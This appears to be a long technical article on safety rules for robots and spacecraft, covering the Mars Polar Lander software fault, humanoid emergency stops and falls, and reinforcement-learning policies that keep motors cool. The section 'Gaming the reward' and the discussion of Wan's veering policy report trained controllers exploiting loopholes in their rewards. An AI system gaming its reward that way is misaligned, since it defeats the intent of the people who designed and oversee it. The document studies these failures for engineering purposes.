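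Requiring more consecutive readings would not have been a good remedy, because reducing spurious trips usually makes missed or late detections more likely. In the earlier tests, the spurious signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. To reject a 33-millisecond signal every time, the software would need five consecutive readings. The fifth might come as late as 50 milliseconds after a real touchdown, leaving no time to stop the engines.

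The lander's altitude was a much better guide, since a touchdown signal at 1,500 m has to be false. The designers knew this and had written a requirement not to use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but it was missing from the more detailed requirements that the programmers worked from. Another requirement told them to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in the computer's workload had caused trouble on earlier missions. This precaution allowed the software to store a false touchdown signal during the descent. In the software for the 2001 lander, one added line corrected the error by clearing the stored signal before each new check.

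Two chances to catch the error were also missed. In *Testimony of Thomas Young*, Young, who led a separate review of NASA's Mars programme, told a committee of the US Congress that the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly for the test of the complete lander, so the test did not reveal the false signals. He added that engineers did not repeat the test with the right wiring. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, gave them a description of the software that left them with no concerns about it.

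The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, although it had little doubt about this one. Young was more careful, saying that if the lander got as far as firing its descent engines, they almost certainly shut down too early, but that there is no way to know whether it got that far.

### A safe state that makes the robot fall

A robot arm with brakes stays where it is when its power goes off, but a walking robot falls. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Machine safety standards treat a machine as safe once it has lost power.

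The fall can be dangerous. Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2026, puts the weight of the larger humanoids at nearly 200 pounds, or about 90 kg. If a robot 1.7 m tall toppled like a rigid rod, the speed of its head at the floor would be:

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

The force limit for contact with a person's chest required an arm with a moving mass of 10 kg to slow to 0.63 m/s. Manufacturers told the *Journal* that they knew of no humanoid that had seriously hurt or killed anyone. But these robots are only in early workplace trials, so their record so far is weak evidence of how risky they will be once many of them work among people.

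Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes two kinds of stop for Spot, its four-legged robot. One cuts motor power at once, and the other first tries to halt the robot and sit it down. The company's *Robot Services* recommends the gentler stop where possible, because Spot drops when the power goes off abruptly. But sitting down takes time and working motors, so the gentler stop may not be available when a motor or its controller has failed.

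The emergency button on the back of Rainbow Robotics' four-legged RBQ makes the joints resist movement, so the robot settles to the floor. The button in its control app cuts motor power instead. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* warns that the legs do not lock once the power is off, and that the robot can slide, roll or fall on stairs and slopes. It also advises against using the emergency stop for everyday stopping, because each unnecessary stop reduces the robot's controlled stability.

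On the Asimov humanoid, overheating can directly cause a fall. According to Menlo's *Robot Control*, when one motor gets too hot, the robot automatically switches to a mode in which its motors go limp. The manufacturer calls this mode the "safe default". It protects the motor, and it is safe for people if something else is holding the robot up. If the robot is carrying its own weight, it collapses when a motor overheats, even if someone is standing next to it.

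The alternative is to keep the power on and bring the robot to a balanced standstill. Ding and colleagues tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid by interrupting its communications in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but with only twelve trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

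A walking robot takes longer to stop than a robot arm because it has to keep its balance. If one foot is in the air, the robot has to put it down before it can stand still, and braking too hard can make it fall. Ding and colleagues estimate that their robot could take up to about 1.1 seconds to stop after someone crosses the light beams at the edge of its working area. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 m in that time, and the whole working area measured only 3 by 1.5 m.

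The larger problem is that this safe state depends on the controller. In the conventional emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, two heavy-duty relays cut the power, with a calculated rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The G1 instead relies on its balancing policy, which runs on a computer without a safety rating, and nobody has established a failure rate for the policy or the computer. If the policy fails, the emergency stop fails too, so it lacks the independence that makes an ordinary interlock trustworthy.

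A robot can do damage by stopping even if it keeps its balance. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency stops while a G1 took an object from a conveyor, carried it away and put it down. About 28 per cent of stops at moments sampled evenly through the task ended in a collision or a fall. Typically, the legs stood still while the upper body hit something, because the stopping controller moved the arms to a set position without information about their surroundings.

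Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to recognise the states from which a stop would go wrong, so that the robot could stop before it entered one. In a test with the real robot, the network flagged 94 per cent of the unsafe states, but also 30 per cent of the safe ones. In simulation, its detection of unsafe states fell from 89 to 75 per cent when the ground had more grip than usual, because the robot could then trip over its own feet as it stopped.

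At a more cautious setting, the network caught 99.4 per cent of unsafe states in simulation, and Sun and colleagues argue that such a result satisfies SIL 2. This argument is weak because a safety integrity level covers the whole protective function, including its hardware, under real conditions. At that setting, the network also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulated safe states. Ding and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the network, write that such a monitor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

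Some designers try to make the fall shorter or softer. In 2025, Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quoted Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, as saying that humanoids lacked even a basic red-button emergency stop. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Agility had a humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall if it loses power. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) describes a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that reduces the impact of a fall and selects the robot's final pose. This limits damage to the robot, but the robot can still fall on someone.

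For now, keeping people at a distance provides much of the protection. ManualsHive's copy of the *SPOT User Manual* tells people to stay at least 2 m away while Spot is operating, and lists the robot falling or tipping onto people among the causes of injury. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends interrupting a machine at random points in its work and comparing what it does with an approved plan for ending each action. This test would suit legged robots well, because testing the stop only while the robot stands still would miss the problems that Sun and colleagues found.

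### What one measurement leaves out

Most of these failures happened because the rule responded to one measurement when the right action depended on several. Whether to heat a cold battery depends on its charge and how long the night will last. Whether to cut the power to a hot motor depends on whether the robot is standing on that leg and who is beside it.

This explanation fits the Mars Polar Lander less well. Its designers knew that altitude mattered and included it in the rule. The fault lay in how the software combined the two measurements, which shows that adding inputs can create new ways for a rule to fail. The software tracked six binary quantities for each leg, giving 64 combinations. An auditor could list them all and still miss the error, because it depended on the order of events. The software stored a value at 1,500 m and acted on it at 40 m.

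Designers have to choose how much of the situation a rule should depend on. A thermal shutdown that also checks the robot's posture could prevent some falls, but it would need another sensor, a decision about what to do if that sensor fails, and many more tests.

### Repairing a fixed rule

An important advantage of fixed rules is that when one turns out to be wrong, engineers can correct it quickly and predict the effect. Within days of losing contact with Ingenuity, engineers had identified the likely cause and changed one number from Earth. They could predict that the heaters would stay off, the battery would keep more charge, and the electronics would get colder. In 2007, Opportunity's team knew how far the temperature could fall before the survival heaters came on, and could plan the rover's days around that.

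The Mars Polar Lander is even stronger evidence that people can understand a fixed rule after it fails. The review board had no data from the descent, but it found the probable cause by studying the code and testing the legs, and the fix took one line of code. A trained walking policy, by contrast, has no single number that sets how hot a motor may get, so to change its behaviour engineers would normally have to retrain it and then test for unwanted changes elsewhere.

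But a repair needs time and a working connection. Ingenuity's team had both, partly because the helicopter could still recharge the morning after a failed night. The Mars Polar Lander took about a minute to descend to 40 m after unfolding its legs, and it was out of contact throughout. A humanoid whose motors go limp reaches the floor within a second or two. Engineers can correct the shutdown rule for the next robot, but only keeping the motor below the trip point would have prevented this fall.

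## Learned controllers that keep motors cool

To keep a motor below its trip point, a robot has to change how it moves before the motor gets hot. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 entered in running races in Beijing. At first, the robot's thermal shutdown stopped its motors after about 50 m, and it fell. The team retrained the running policy to penalize torque in the leg-swinging hip joints, which heated up most. They also added plates that carry heat away from the motors and a speed limit that drops when the motor electronics get hot. In August 2026 the robot finished a 1,500 m race in 7 minutes 44 seconds. Its electronics peaked at 119 °C, 11 °C below the shutdown temperature.

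The race doesn't show how much the retraining contributed, because the plates and the speed limit were also new. Inami and colleagues left temperature itself out of the training because motor heating is hard to simulate. Other teams have included temperature and compared the resulting policies with a baseline policy.

### Why training barely registers heat

Reinforcement learning works well only when the consequences of a command soon show up in the reward. A walking robot's motors heat up over tens of minutes, but the simulated trials of Qian and colleagues last 20 seconds. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 W of heat in a Go2 motor would eventually make it about 20 °C hotter, but warms it by only about half a degree in 20 seconds. A reward based on motor temperature is therefore almost the same for a gait that will overheat the robot as for one that won't.

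Longer trials would not solve the problem. A 30-minute trial takes 90 times as much simulation as a 20-second one, and training discounts later rewards. If the policy issues fifty commands a second and each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one, and a shutdown half an hour away counts for practically nothing.

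If a simulator doesn't model heat, overheating may appear only on the real robot. The humanoid in *FALCON* (2025) carried more than 3 kg in each hand in simulation, but the real robot's wrist motors quickly overheated with more than about 2 kg per arm. It could still pull a cart, because that took only short bursts of torque.

Training is easier when the heat builds up within seconds. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to swing along monkey bars. They penalised an estimate of winding temperature that rises from zero to its maximum in just over a second at full torque.

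### A reward for slower warming near the limit

Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, built an 89 cm walking robot of the animated snowman Olaf. Small motors in its slim neck have to hold up a large head under a costume that traps heat, and they often overheated in early tests. The team gave the policy the motor temperatures as input and subtracted points whenever a neck motor broke this condition:

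−dT/dt + γ(T_max − T) ≥ 0

T is the motor's temperature and T_max is the limit, 80 °C for Olaf, so T_max − T is the remaining margin. The rate of warming, dT/dt, has a minus sign because warming uses up the margin. The constant γ sets how fast the motor may warm for each degree of margin, and is unrelated to the discount factor for later rewards.

Solving the inequality for dT/dt gives the highest permitted rate of warming, γ(T_max − T). For Olaf, γ is 0.312 per second. A motor at 75 °C may warm by up to 1.6 °C a second, one at 79 °C by up to 0.3 °C a second, and one at 80 °C not at all. At 82 °C, the motor has to cool by at least 0.6 °C a second.

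This is an example of a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that allows a quantity to approach its limit only at a rate that shrinks as it gets closer, so that it never crosses the limit. An engineer can enforce such a condition on every command, but Müller and colleagues used it only as a term in the reward. The policy loses points in proportion to how far the warming exceeds the permitted rate, but the excess is still possible. This term helps training because the rate of warming responds to torque at once, whereas the temperature takes time to change.

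The value of γ is based on how fast an idle motor cools. In the team's thermal model, a motor at 85 °C, the highest temperature the reward takes into account, cools by about 1.56 °C a second when it produces no torque, which is exactly the rate the condition requires at that temperature. With a larger γ, the policy would lose points even with the motor idle.

Müller and colleagues tested the policy while the robot looked up and slowly turned its head from side to side. Without the thermal reward, a neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and they stopped the test to protect the motor. With the reward, the robot repeated the motion for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the last minute. Near the limit, the policy brought the head closer to level, which took more torque at first but less afterwards. As a result, the joints were on average about 8 degrees away from the positions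 the animators wanted.

### The same reward on a walking robot

Olaf's neck is a relatively easy case because it heats quickly. The thermal model Müller and colleagues fitted to it has a time constant of about 26 seconds, compared with about 39 minutes for a Go2 motor in still air.

Qian and colleagues applied the same condition to all twelve motors of a Unitree A1, with a limit of 60 °C. The margin T_max − T hardly changes in a 20-second trial, so the penalty depends heavily on the motor's starting temperature. They started many simulated robots with motors already close to the limit or up to 10 °C above it, so that the policy could train with hot motors without a long warm-up.

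The real A1 robot carried 3 kg over flat ground at 1 m/s under this policy and under a baseline policy trained without the temperature penalty. Under the baseline policy, it stopped after about 7 minutes because the front-left knee motor overheated. Under the thermal policy, it walked for about 27 minutes, until the battery was empty, and every motor stayed below 60 °C.

The team ran the tests outdoors and could not start them at the same motor temperature, but this probably explains little of the difference. If the knee motor warmed from 30 to 60 °C in seven minutes, it gained about 4 °C a minute, so starting 10 °C cooler would have added only two or three minutes.

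A more serious drawback is that the policy makes the robot walk cautiously even when its motors are cool, which Qian and colleagues say limits it on steep slopes and stairs. The reward may be partly responsible, because it treats every temperature below 55 °C as 55 °C when calculating the margin. The permitted rate of warming is therefore the same at 20 °C as at 55 °C. But the same gait warms a cold motor faster than a hot one, because a cold motor loses less heat to the air. Ségas and colleagues therefore object to rewards based on the rate of warming, which depend on the robot's temperature at the start of the trial as well as on the quality of its gait.

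### How posture reduces heat

Qian and colleagues used a simulation to find the source of the A1's savings. Under both policies, the feet pushed on the ground with similar vertical force because they supported the same weight. The thermal policy needed much less joint torque because it held the body higher and at a different tilt, so the same torque at a joint produced more upward force at the foot.

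A simplified leg shows why height matters so much. Suppose the thigh and the lower leg are each 20 cm long, and the foot is directly below the hip. The torque at the knee is then:

knee torque = force on the foot × horizontal distance from the knee to the foot

When the hip is 28 cm above the ground, the knee sticks out by 14.3 cm, and a force of 100 N requires a knee torque of 14.3 N m. At a hip height of 34 cm, the knee sticks out by only 10.5 cm and the torque falls to 10.5 N m. Since heat grows with the square of torque, standing 6 cm higher cuts the heat in the knee motor by 46 per cent.

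The Go2 shows the same change. Ségas and colleagues describe the baseline gait as crouched and the thermal gait as level and upright. They removed a reward term for body height because the robot stood taller without it once the policy lost points for heat.

But a nearly straight leg can't extend much further to reach a lower step or to push off, so a robot may need to crouch on difficult ground even though this heats the knees.

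### A policy that corrects another policy

Wan and colleagues wanted the A1 to stay agile while cool and to change its gait only as it warmed up, which is why they trained a second policy to correct the first. The walking policy learned on slopes, stairs and rough ground without any reward for low temperatures. The team then left it unchanged while the correcting policy learned to adjust each command:

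target joint angle = default angle + walking command + correction

The correcting policy receives the original walking rewards, minus penalties for warming the motors and for making large corrections. Wan and colleagues designed the warming penalty to be almost zero when the motors are cool and to grow steeply above about 50 °C. The policy therefore scores higher if it leaves the gait unchanged while the motors are cool.

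Wan and colleagues also tried to teach a single network both tasks. On difficult terrain, the simulated robot learned to stand still, which avoids the heat of walking but fails the walking task. They attribute this to the large difference between an agile gait and one that keeps the motors cool. They then retrained the network on nearly flat ground to get a working policy for comparison. This put it at a disadvantage on stairs, so its failures there are weak evidence that a single network can't do both.

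Outdoors, each policy had to walk an A1 carrying a 3 kg load along a route of about 650 m with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. With the walking policy alone, a front-left leg motor passed its limit after about 5 minutes, less than halfway along. With the single thermal network, the robot lost its balance and fell going down the stairs. With the correcting policy, the robot finished the route in about 13 minutes, and no motor reached 50 °C. The corrections grew as the motors warmed, mainly in the joints that swing the legs and bend the knees. This run stopped at the end of the route, so the robot might have been able to walk for much longer.

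Wan and colleagues also ran 300 simulated trials for each terrain, again with a 3 kg load. When the motors started at 58 °C, the robot overheated in about 70 per cent of trials with the walking policy alone, but in fewer than 10 per cent with the correcting policy. However, the correcting policy also let the robot veer off its path in about 70 per cent of trials on stairs and 45 per cent on slopes, a problem the outdoor test had not revealed. The robot veered because turning away slowed the heating, but a robot that turns unexpectedly on a staircase could walk into someone.

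### Rewarding a low final temperature

Motors heat slowly, so Ségas and colleagues base the reward on the final temperatures the motors would reach if the robot kept its current gait. A computer can estimate these from about a second of walking.

The estimate comes from a thermal model with 13 nodes, one for each of the Go2's motors and one for its body. For each motor i, the model has the form:

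C dT_i/dt = heat_i − G_i(T_i − T_air) − Σ G_ij(T_i − T_j)

This is the one-node model with an added term for the heat that flows to neighbouring motors and the body. The heat entering a motor now includes heat from friction and from its electronics, and each G is the heat flow in watts per degree of temperature difference. At the final temperatures, dT_i/dt is zero for every node. This leaves 13 equations with 13 unknown temperatures, which a computer can solve in microseconds, fast enough to repeat at every training step.

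To fit the model, the team recorded two runs of more than four hours each on one robot. They also measured the electrical power the robot drew, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and G in the model would leave the temperatures the same. A model fitted only to temperatures put the robot's idle power at 18 W, whereas the measured value was 44 W. The final model's average error was below 1 °C on runs not used for fitting, including runs with a second Go2 and with loads of up to 10 kg.

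The reward has to concentrate on the hottest motor, since one is enough to shut the robot down. It converts each predicted temperature to a score x that is 0 at 40 °C or below and 1 at 80 °C, then combines the twelve scores:

penalty = (average of x²⁰)^(1/20)

Suppose one motor is predicted to reach 80 °C and the other eleven 60 °C, which gives a penalty of 0.88. The penalty drops to 0.66 if the hot motor's prediction falls to 70 °C, but stays at 0.88 if the predictions for all eleven cooler motors fall to 50 °C instead. An ordinary average would reward the policy more for cooling the eleven motors, even though they were not going to cause a shutdown.

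In the model, faster movement brings more cooling air, so a policy could have improved its score by walking faster than commanded. To prevent this, the team used the commanded speed in the calculation instead of the actual speed. They added the thermal penalty only after 5,000 rounds of training, when the policy could already handle stairs and slopes.

The thermal policy kept the Go2 walking with a 5 kg load for 174 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the baseline policy. Without a load, the robot also walked laps of a 239 m factory circuit with a steep staircase and a ramp. The baseline policy completed 25 laps in 111 minutes before thermal shutdown. The thermal policy completed 47 laps in 193 minutes before the battery ran out, and its hottest motor reached 64 °C.

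In simulation, the controller that kept the Go2's motors cooler followed speed commands slightly less accurately on stairs. At a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, its speed error there was 0.02 to 0.03 m/s larger than the baseline policy's. Even on the hardest training terrains, at least 99.7 per cent of the simulated robots crossed them without falling.

### How much a plain torque penalty achieves

Because most of the heat comes from torque, a designer could penalise squared torque and leave out the thermal model. Ségas and colleagues tested this in simulation, using the largest torque penalty that still let the policy learn to walk on every terrain. The table gives the final temperature their model predicts for the hottest motor at 1 m/s with a 5 kg load and air at 30 °C.

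| Training | Hottest predicted motor |
|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 131 °C |
| Baseline policy with a squared-torque penalty | 80 °C |
| Thermal reward, as used on the robot | 72 °C |
| Thermal reward, 50 per cent stronger | 67 °C |

The thermal policy used on the robot kept motors 59 degrees cooler than the baseline policy, and the plain torque penalty alone kept them 51 degrees cooler. A team without a thermal model could therefore get most of the benefit by adding one term to the reward. At half the strength used on the robot, the thermal reward did no better than the torque penalty.

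The remaining eight-degree difference between the policies matters because 80 °C is close to the shutdown temperature of about 86 °C. With the 5 kg load, the predicted temperature was 4.6 °C higher for the gait measured on the real robot than for the simulated gait. If the torque-penalty policy had the same gap, its hottest motor would settle at about 85 °C, leaving almost no margin for a warmer room or a heavier load. The thermal policy's hottest motor would settle at about 77 °C. But Ségas and colleagues did not run the torque-penalty policy on the robot, so nobody knows whether it would have overheated.

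This result suggests that much of the improvement in the A1 experiments might have been possible without motor temperatures or a thermal model, because neither Qian and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues penalised torque or power in their baseline rewards. Their experiments show that thermal training works better than ignoring heat, but not that it works better than simply penalising torque or power.

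Designers can also weight a torque penalty towards the most heavily loaded joint. In *Brace Yourself* (Zhang, Lehnert and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid's shoulder motor was always the first arm motor to approach its thermal limit, so the team used a penalty based on the fourth power of torque, which discourages loading one joint heavily.

### More torque, but less overheating

Reducing the total torque is the wrong goal for some robots. The Unitree Go2-W is a version of the Go2 with a wheel at the end of each leg. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) compared the manufacturer's controller with a learned policy, both at 1 m/s in air at about 28 °C. With the manufacturer's controller, a motor reached 84 °C after 34 minutes and the robot shut down. With the learned policy, the hottest motor levelled off at around 60 °C,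 and the robot was still running when the test ended after 51 minutes.

The table shows the average squared torque per motor, in (N m)², as estimated by the robot's own motor controllers.

| Joint | Manufacturer's controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | 20.5 | 7.8 |
| Thigh | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Calf | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Wheel | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Total | 40.3 | 46.3 |

The total rose by 15 per cent, but the load on the hips fell by more than 60 per cent. The hip motors sit inside the body, where they probably cool poorly. The thigh and calf motors are exposed to the air and could take on more work without overheating.

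Matsuzawa and colleagues traced the hip load to the way the robot rolls. The wheels can't steer, and the robot's weight gradually pushes its legs apart as it drives straight ahead. The hip motors then have to work against tyre friction. The learned policy lifts each foot from time to time and puts it back under the body.

The team trained this policy without using temperature, and encouraged foot-lifting indirectly by penalising uneven effort between the four legs and abrupt changes in the commands. When they removed both penalties, the robot kept its wheels on the ground under all three policies they trained. This approach required the engineers to find out first which joint was overheating and why. A thermal model like that of Ségas and colleagues would account for the poor cooling of the hips automatically, but someone would have to fit one to the Go2-W.

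In simulation, the cooler gait reliably climbed only steps up to 7 cm high, so for staircases Matsuzawa and colleagues used another policy, which managed 23 cm but heated the motors more. The robot can't yet choose between the two, so people have to specify in advance where it should switch.

### What a fixed cut-off cannot do

A thermal shutdown can stop a motor that is too hot, but it can't change the robot's gait to keep the motor cool. With a 5 kg load, the Go2's baseline gait was predicted to heat the motor to 131 °C, so any trip point low enough to protect the motor would eventually have stopped the robot. The motor warmed from about 22 to 86 °C in 19 minutes, an average of more than 3 °C a minute, so raising the trip point by 4 °C would have delayed the shutdown by only a minute or two.

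A torque cap acts earlier, but it does not change the robot's posture either. If a crouching robot needs 14 N m at the knee and the cap allows only 11 N m, the leg gives way. The same cap would be enough if the robot stood a few centimetres higher. To walk at that height, the robot needs a controller that coordinates all its joints, which a rule for a single motor does not do.

A fixed rule can reduce heat without cutting torque if it acts on the speed command. In Inami and colleagues' 100 m race, the motor electronics reached 120 °C about 22 seconds after the start, and the rule began lowering the speed limit from 5.6 m/s. The electronics peaked at 123 °C, and the robot finished in 24.3 seconds without falling. The rule kept the motors running only by slowing the robot down, whereas the A1 and the Go2, under their thermal policies, kept walking at about the commanded speed and changed their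 gait instead.

A simple cut-off also cannot shift work from one joint to another, as the controller on the Go2-W does. An engineer could write a controller to do this, but would have to work out how every change in one leg affects the robot's balance. Reinforcement learning finds ways to shift the work by trial and error, provided that the reward differs between gaits that lead to different temperatures.

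### How strong the hardware evidence is

Each of these comparisons on a real robot seems to rest on one long run per policy, or very few. Ségas and colleagues tested their thermal model on 21 runs, but only two ended with an empty battery, which is consistent with one on flat ground and one at the factory. Single runs can't show how much endurance varies from day to day or between robots.

However, the differences are so large that ordinary variation is unlikely to explain them. The Go2 walked nine times as long with the thermal policy. Its measured temperatures also closely followed a model that the team had fitted to other runs, which makes the result more convincing than the running times alone would.

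In both Go2 comparisons, the thermal policy ran in a warmer room than the baseline. With the 5 kg load, the room was at 26 °C for the thermal policy and 22 °C for the baseline. At the factory, it was at 25 °C for the thermal policy and 23 °C for the baseline. A motor's final temperature rises roughly as much as the air temperature, so the gap between the two policies would probably have been larger at equal room temperatures.

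The outdoor runs of the Go2-W had the opposite bias, because the learned policy was tested in cooler weather. The manufacturer's controller overheated in October at 25 to 27 °C, while the learned policy completed the 2.8 km course six times in December at 7 to 13 °C. These runs are therefore weak evidence of how much the policy helped. The separate test at 28 °C is much better evidence, because both controllers ran under the same conditions.

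The comparison also depends on the baseline policy, since a weak one would make any thermal training look good. But overheating is not limited to poorly trained research policies. The Go2 also overheats with its manufacturer's own controller, after about two hours at 1 m/s in a 27 °C room, even without a load. The 19-minute figure, however, applies only to one policy with one load.

The most useful missing experiment is a run of the Go2 with the plain torque penalty, under the same 5 kg load and at the same room temperature as the thermal policy. Several runs of each policy, in alternating order, would show whether the thermal model is worth the extra work. Ségas and colleagues have published 48 hours of recordings from two robots, so other teams can at least check the model without overheating their own robots.

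## Why learned safety behaviour is not a limit

The thermal policies kept the motors of the Go2 and the A1 cool, but nothing in either network prevents it from issuing a command that would overheat a motor. Training only made such commands less likely in the conditions it covered. How far an engineer can rely on the policies depends on which behaviour the reward encouraged and how closely the robot's work resembles its training.

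### A penalty is a price

Suppose a policy receives 1.0 point a step for walking fast, 0.6 for walking slowly, and a penalty of 0.3 for overheating. Walking fast and overheating then scores 0.7, more than walking slowly, so training favours the policy that overheats. A penalty of 0.5 would reverse this, but only for that task. If a steep slope cuts the reward for slow walking to 0.4 and the reward for fast walking stays at 1.0, walking fast and overheating scores 0.5, which is again more than walking slowly.

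The Go2's thermal reward sets a trade-off of this kind. Ségas and colleagues subtract 0.2 times the thermal penalty at every step. In the earlier example with one hot motor, lowering its predicted temperature from 80 to 70 °C cut the penalty by 0.22, which raised the reward by 0.044 points. Under the speed formula that Qian and colleagues use for the A1, a robot loses the same amount by missing its commanded speed by about 0.1 m/s. A policy trained on both terms would gain nothing by cooling the motor that much if doing so made the robot miss its commanded speed by more than about 0.1 m/s.

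Giving safety more weight in the reward also has drawbacks. When Ségas and colleagues made the thermal reward 50 per cent stronger, the simulated Go2 followed speed commands less accurately on stairs, rough ground and downhill slopes, so they kept the lower weight. In a more extreme case, Wan and colleagues' single network for the A1 learned to stand still on difficult terrain.

Sometimes the designer wants overloading a motor to be penalised rather than forbidden. Qian and colleagues' reward has twelve terms, and the penalty for ending a trial early, typically by falling, is 200 points. A robot about to fall can therefore score higher by overloading a hot motor for half a second than by protecting it, whereas it might fall under a strict torque limit.

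### Limits that hold only on average

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state a limit and leaves the price to the training program. Many versions score a policy like this:

score = average reward − λ × (average cost − budget)

The program might measure how many minutes a motor spends above its temperature limit in each run. While the average is above the allowed number, the program raises λ, the penalty for each minute. When the average falls below that number, it lowers λ again.

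The budget applies to the average, not to each run. Suppose 1,000 one-hour runs average 0.05 minutes over the limit. Every run may have gone over for three seconds, too briefly to heat the motor much. Or 999 runs may have stayed below the limit while one spent 50 minutes above it and burned out the motor. The program sets the same penalty in both cases because the average is the same. *SteinGate* (2026) describes the same problem, in which a policy meets such a budget by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs.

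A stricter test averages only the worst tenth of the runs. This average is still three seconds in the first case but rises to 30 seconds in the second. That is ten times the budget, so the test reveals a problem, but it still greatly understates a 50-minute failure.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) applied this test to five standard training methods on three simulated navigation tasks. The robot received points for each step in which it broke a safety rule, with a budget of 25 points per episode. Across the nine combinations of method and task they report, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

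Only one of the nine combinations met the budget on average. Its mean cost was 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. That policy also barely did its task, scoring 2.9 where three other methods scored about 25. The other eight exceeded the budget even on average. The results therefore include only one clear case of a good average hiding bad episodes, and more evidence that constrained training can miss its intended limit.

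Tetteh and Fleming also tried four families of stricter constraints, in 38 training runs. As the penalty for breaking a rule rose, the task score fell towards zero, but the worst tenth stayed far over budget. But on two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget and kept a high score. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. For motor heat, a policy can probably do so when walking on flat ground, because an upright gait is both cool and fast, but it may not be able to when climbing steep stairs with a heavy load.

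### Conditions outside the training

The Go2's thermal policy does not sense temperature, and its training assumed air at 30 °C. With a 5 kg load in air at 40 °C, the hottest motor would settle at about 87 °C, just above the shutdown temperature, and the policy would keep commanding the same gait. A blocked vent could overheat a motor in the same way. These are inferences from the design, not test results.

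The A1's policy receives motor temperatures, so it can respond to a hot day. But Qian and colleagues trained it only with air temperatures between 0 and 35 °C and loads of up to 4 kg. Outside those ranges the network still produces commands, and nothing in its output marks them as less reliable. A broken sensor could be worse than a hot day, because if it reports extreme cold, the policy gets no signal to spare the motor. An interlock can stop the robot when a reading is impossible.

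Physical obstruction can cause trouble more quickly. Many walking policies output a target position for each joint, and *SATA* (2025) notes that if a leg gets stuck, the policy may aggressively try to force the joint into position. If the joint's controller applies 40 N m per radian of error and the leg is stuck half a radian from its target, the motor produces a steady 20 N m. On the Go2 this generates 198 W of heat, enough to take a thigh motor from 60 °C to shutdown in about a minute. *SATA* instead trains a policy to command torque directly, which lets the leg yield more easily.

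### Gaming the reward

Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the designer never intended. Engineers call this reward hacking. Ségas and colleagues avoided one case by calculating the Go2's cooling from its commanded speed. If they had used the measured speed, walking at 1.4 m/s instead of 1 m/s would have raised a front-leg motor's modelled heat loss by about 9 per cent for the same temperature difference.

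They also rejected a penalty on the differences between motor temperatures. A policy can reduce this penalty by heating the cool motors instead of spreading the load. If one motor is heading for 80 °C and eleven for 60 °C, raising all eleven to 80 °C removes the penalty and leaves the robot closer to shutdown.

Engineers can close such loopholes once they recognise them. Wan and colleagues' correcting policy let the A1 veer off its path to slow the heating, but it passed its outdoor test before simulations revealed the problem. A thermal shutdown has no such scoring loophole, because it compares a sensor reading with a set temperature. A policy can still avoid the shutdown in an unwelcome way, but it can't make a correct reading of 90 °C count as 80 °C.

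### Tests of vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. Most learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and their training usually includes no term for contact force or motor torque. Benchmarks have mainly measured how often the models complete a task. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to check whether the robots stay within physical limits during the task.

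*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 such policies in simulation against eight rules, including a contact force ceiling of 200 N and a joint torque cap of 87 N m. On tabletop tasks, the fifteen policies that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. In simulated kitchens, 38 to 56 per cent of successful runs broke a rule. Safety did not improve with performance among five kitchen policies tested on the same starting conditions. Their success rates ranged from 43 to 82 per cent, but the share of safe runs stayed near 50 per cent.

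In the kitchens, 34 to 52 per cent of runs exceeded the force ceiling, depending on the policy, while no run in either setting exceeded the torque cap. But Fan and colleagues set that cap at 87 N m for every joint, although the wrist joints of the simulated arm are rated for only 12 N m. A wrist could therefore have exceeded its own limit several times over without exceeding the cap.

Many of the force violations were brief, and those on the tabletop tasks typically lasted a single control step of 50 milliseconds. When Fan and colleagues counted only violations lasting at least two steps, the number on the tabletop tasks fell by 64 per cent, but the fifteen successful policies still broke some rule in 10 to 22 per cent of runs. Some tasks may also require high force. In one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the problem may be the task or the rule.

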